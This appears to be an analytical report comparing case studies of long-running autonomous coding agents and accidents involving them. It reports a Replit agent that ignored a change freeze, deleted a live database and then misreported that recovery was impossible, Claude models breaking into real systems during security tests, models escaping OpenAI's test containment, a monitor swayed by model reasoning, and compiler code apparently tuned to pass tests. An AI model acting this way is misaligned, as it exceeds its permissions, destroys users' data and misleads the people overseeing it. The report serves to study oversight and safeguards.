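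Three engineers ran the project at first, and the team later grew to seven. They set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and checked the outcomes. Human review was optional, and other agents gradually took over almost all reviewing. The project averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, so reading all the code would have meant more than 2,300 lines a day for each engineer.

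The early work went slowly, which Lopopolo blames on missing tools and structure, not on Codex. Later, the Friday clean-ups took a fifth of the team's week and still did not keep up with the agents. The scheduled agents that replaced the clean-ups catch bad patterns daily, before the patterns spread far.

Lopopolo's account omits the token cost and the number of faults that reached users, and no outsider has examined the code. The tenfold saving is the team's own estimate and may be unreliable, since developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

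### Anthropic's game maker and music program

Anthropic compared a single agent with its full harness of planner, builder and evaluator by giving both the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. Both used Opus 4.5. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full harness took six hours and cost $200.

The single agent's program looked right until Anthropic's engineer tried to play a game. The characters appeared on screen but ignored the controls, because the code that defined them had no working connection to the code that ran the game. The harness planned 16 features, and its game was playable. According to the summary *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, the harness's evaluator had caught faults such as a fill tool that placed tiles only at the two ends of a drag. The remaining defects included a character that could sink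 into a platform after a jump and a level with a wall too high to get past.

Anthropic ran the single agent and the harness only once each, and the engineer who built the harness judged both results. The harness also had 22 times the single agent's budget. If one in ten single-agent attempts produced a working game, 22 attempts would produce at least one about 90% of the time, although someone would have to play the games to find it. Anthropic did not test repeated single-agent attempts, so the comparison doesn't show that the harness was the best way to spend $200.

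The music program built with the simplified harness took four hours and cost $124. It had a working timeline, mixer and playback controls, and the engineer made a short song just by giving instructions to its built-in agent. The evaluator's second report still listed missing functions, including splitting clips and resizing them by dragging. Anthropic calls the program far from professional software, and had no single-agent version to compare it with.

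### Cursor's browser

The code editor company Cursor had agents build a web browser to test how many could work together. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes hundreds of agents that wrote over a million lines of code in close to a week. Planning agents created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. Nobody could redirect the agents during a run except by stopping it.

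The agents had the published web standards to work from, a strict compiler, and reference images to compare with their own screenshots. Lin still let them commit code with small errors, because requiring every commit to compile would have made thousands of agents wait for one another, and most errors disappeared within a few commits.

Two days after Cursor published its post, the developer embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) found no version that compiled among the last 100 commits and suspected that none ever had. Those commits are too few to support that suspicion, because the project had nearly 30,000 from about three weeks of work, and 100 cover less than two hours at the average rate. Still, Cursor had announced a browser without pointing to any version that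 worked.

Cursor then added build instructions, and Willison got the browser running, as reported in a note also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026). In Lin's later demonstration, the browser loaded Wikipedia and CNN a little slowly and without JavaScript, which one of the agents had switched off. The agents had used existing libraries for JavaScript and part of the page layout, so "from scratch" was only partly true. Lin had never told them which parts to write themselves.

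Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates the code's maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5% of systems the company sees. It estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. The rating comes from a tool the company sells and covers how the code is organised, not whether pages display correctly. The company counted over three million lines, so it may have measured a later or broader version than the one Lin described.

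The cost is unknown. Software Improvement Group repeats an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens, or several million dollars. Willison reproduces a status screen from a later run that shows about 13.4 billion tokens used after 46 hours, with roughly 120 agents active. At that rate per agent, 2,000 agents would use less than a trillion tokens in a week. The published estimate therefore either covers much more than the main run or is too high.

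Cursor had a clearer success with a narrower job, when a long-running agent made video rendering in one of the company's products 25 times faster. Cursor merged that code. Agents also spent over three weeks moving Cursor's editor from one interface library to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

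### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler over two weeks in February 2026 or shortly before. They produced 100,000 lines of code, using nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions and just under $20,000 of tokens. The agents ran in containers without internet access or permission prompts. This arrangement was sensible, since one agent accidentally shut down its own loop.

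Carlini did not direct the agents while they worked. Most of the human effort went into tests, because agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests are wrong. Public test suites for C compilers already existed, and each agent could pick a different failing test. Dividing the work this way failed when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because compiling it is one enormous task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

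Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. The harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled with the agents' compiler. If it failed, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. This let agents fix different bugs in different files at the same time.

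The finished compiler passes 99% of most test suites and can build Linux for three processor families. On one, it relies on GCC for a small part of the start-up code. The programs it compiles run less efficiently than those GCC compiles with all optimisation turned off. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes, but could not fix several of the remaining faults without causing more.

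*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) is an outside assessment by the creator of LLVM, a compiler toolkit that much of the industry uses. Lattner compares the agents' work to that of a strong undergraduate team. Several design choices seemed aimed at passing the tests, so Lattner doubts that the compiler will handle other programs well. Lattner also thinks the model learned from the code of GCC and LLVM in training. The case is therefore good evidence that agents can rebuild a well-understood kind of program, but weaker evidence that they can build unfamiliar ones.

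### HumanLayer's abandoned code

In July 2025, HumanLayer, a small company that sells tools for working with coding agents, tried to do without human code review. *Why Software Factories Fail* (Horthy, 2026), written by the company's founder, describes how a fault eventually appeared that the agents could not repair, however carefully the engineers prompted them. While the site was down, someone had to work through code that nobody had read for three months.

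The experiment lasted three or four months, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink*. The team deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. The agents produced 30,000 to 40,000 lines, including a needlessly complicated control system spread over four processes, and the company abandoned all of it. The Foundation calls the project "lightly supervised", but Horthy describes it as fully unsupervised, so it is unclear how much people checked the agents' work.

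HumanLayer went back to reading every line of code. To make this bearable, its engineers first agree with the agent on the design, down to the types and functions. Horthy estimates that 30 minutes of this planning saves hours of review. Horthy attributes the failure to training, which rewards models for passing tests, while a bad design causes problems months later, too late to affect the reward. This is plausible, but Horthy admits having no benchmark that proves it, and HumanLayer's product supports this way of planning.

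StrongDM, a security software company, took the opposite course. Its AI team, also founded in July 2025, has a rule that people must neither write nor review code, Willison reports. The team relies on specifications and test scenarios instead, and suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer. At that rate, Carlini's compiler cost as much as 20 days of tokens for one engineer. Nobody outside StrongDM has published a measurement of its code comparable to the one of Cursor's browser, so we can't tell from the two companies' experiences whether the rule is wise.

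### What the builds had to work with

| Build | Checks available from outside | Specification | Length of work | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's product | User feedback | The team's changing requirements | Five months | The team |
| Game maker | None | One sentence, expanded by an agent | Six hours | The harness's designer |
| Cursor's browser | Reference images | Published web standards | About a week | Cursor, then outsiders |
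| C compiler | Test suites and GCC | An established language | Two weeks | Test suites, Carlini, Lattner |
| HumanLayer's code | Not reported | Not reported | Three or four months | The company |

The compiler's success is the best supported, largely because other people had already written tests for it. Cursor's agents also had detailed specifications, but these didn't stop faulty commits, which Cursor allowed in order to keep thousands of agents busy. Outsiders found a broken build. Carlini tightened the compiler's checks when old features began to fail. This difference in checking probably contributed to the difference in results, but the projects also used different models, and a browser may be harder to build than a compiler.

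OpenAI and HumanLayer both ran agents for months with little human reading of the code. OpenAI shipped a product, while HumanLayer threw its code away. Size can't explain the difference, since OpenAI's repository was at least 25 times larger. OpenAI enforced a fixed structure and continuously removed bad patterns, whereas HumanLayer deliberately left them in, which fits the view that the checks mattered. But HumanLayer started with weaker models, and OpenAI's team had a strong interest in making its own product work.

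The biggest gap in these case reports is the lack of older codebases. Horthy thinks agents begin to struggle with a codebase after three to six months, and OpenAI's product had only just reached that age when Lopopolo described it. The game maker, the browser and the compiler were all new programs, finished or set aside within weeks. Ordinary development involves more work on existing code. Yoon writes in *Can software factories actually work?* that at the analytics company PostHog, 63% of changed lines are in existing files and fixes are the most common kind of commit.

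### Which cases people publish

One compiler that builds Linux proves that agents can write one. A good case report can also explain how something went wrong, as Carlini does with the agents that overwrote one another's fixes. But it can't show how often other teams would get the same result. It also can't isolate the cause of a success, because nobody reran the project with one part changed.

Unlike most reports, Carlini's describes some of the failures that came before the success. Carlini tried the same project with every model in the Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

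Teams rarely write up unremarkable results. Suppose 1,000 teams let agents work unsupervised, and ten of the projects succeed spectacularly while ten end in disaster. If half of those 20 teams publish an account, along with 1% of the other 980, readers will find about 20 accounts. About half of the accounts will describe extreme outcomes, although only 2% of the projects had one.

Stories of extreme success and extreme failure both attracted attention in 2026. A week after the failed attempts to build Cursor's browser, Fortune (2026) reported that the experiment had tested whether agents could sustain such a project and that the answer was "mostly yes". HumanLayer's story of failure also spread widely, according to Yoon. The companies behind these stories sell coding agents, models or tools for supervising them, so each had a commercial reason to tell its own story.

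Estimating how often things go wrong requires data on ordinary projects, which also has problems. Horthy cites a report on 22,000 developers by Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics. In the report, high AI adoption is associated with 242.7% more incidents per pull request and 57.9% more incidents per month. If both figures were calculated from the same totals, the teams would have merged less than half as many pull requests as before, but Faros also reports that output rose. The two averages probably weight teams differently, so neither reliably measures how much more often agents' code fails.

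### Lost data and lost orders

Accident reports are most useful for identifying which safeguard was missing. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with the coding service Replit. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but Replit's agent deleted the application's live database. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored.

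The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent still had the access to delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the service would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. With that separation, an agent that ignores an instruction can destroy only test data. Lemkin's experience is also a reason not to rely on an agent's account of the damage, since a user who believed the agent might not have tried to restore anything.

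Replit's customer could still recover the deleted data, unlike the company in the nine-second deletion that Beno cites. A backup that the agent had no credentials to access would have survived that deletion.

Large companies have had accidents too, but the agents' part in them is harder to establish. Horthy shows a Financial Times report that an AI coding tool, Kiro, took down an Amazon service in December 2025. Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error". The distinction matters less for oversight, because a safeguard should also hold when a user makes a mistake. Horthy also shows a Business Insider headline about a 90-day reset at Amazon after "code mishaps" caused millions of lost orders. "Code mishaps" could include mistakes by people as well as agents, so the headline is weak evidence against agents in particular.

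### Anthropic's security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations while being tested on their ability to break into computers. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the real internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that limit the released models' use for hacking.

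The test lacked a network block that had been checked before it began. Falsely telling the model that it was offline may have made things worse, because a model that treats its targets as simulated has less reason to hold back. Live monitoring was also missing or failed, since Anthropic discovered the break-ins only when it later reviewed the transcripts.

Internet access only partly explains what the models did. In an alignment assessment published in September, Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide this. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the assessment contradicts the explanation that Anthropic gave in July. Anthropic had all the transcripts and still changed its explanation within six weeks.

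The commentary also describes a monitor that was persuaded by the model's own reasoning. Anthropic withheld such reasoning from Claude Code's action classifier because of the same risk.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, rather than through a misconfiguration. The model took unauthorised actions on live systems. Blocking all network access would have defeated the purpose of the test, so the testers needed a narrower limit on which systems the model could reach.

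Unlike most accident reports, these allow a rough estimate of frequency. Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have had internet access. That search found three incidents and missed a fourth, which Anthropic disclosed in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Four incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000, though incidents that share a misconfiguration are not independent. The rate applies only to models instructed to break into computers, not to ordinary coding sessions.

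The agent that ran the first search missed one of the four known incidents, which shows that automated searches can overlook cases. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more, but that is reassuring only to the extent that it was better than the first. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate independently, with access to further transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

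### OpenAI's pauses

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused staff access to a model trained for very long tasks. The model had failed in ways that tests before its internal release had missed, and its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The next day, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, in an incident that affected the AI company Hugging Face.

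In August OpenAI announced that it had halted some of its training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause mainly to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI also introduced a new monitoring system that, according to Fortune (2026), must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run.

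That rule lets a model keep working for up to an hour after the system first detects a problem, so the rule suits a training run that is slowly going wrong better than a sudden break-in.

A month later, despite the August measures, a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI now runs its most advanced training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually probe the containment for weaknesses.

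The pause gave OpenAI time to repair the containment but could not undo what the model had already done online. Cutting training off from the internet does more to prevent a repeat, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing in time. Anthropic's testers also believed their models were offline, so the continual probing matters as much as cutting off access.
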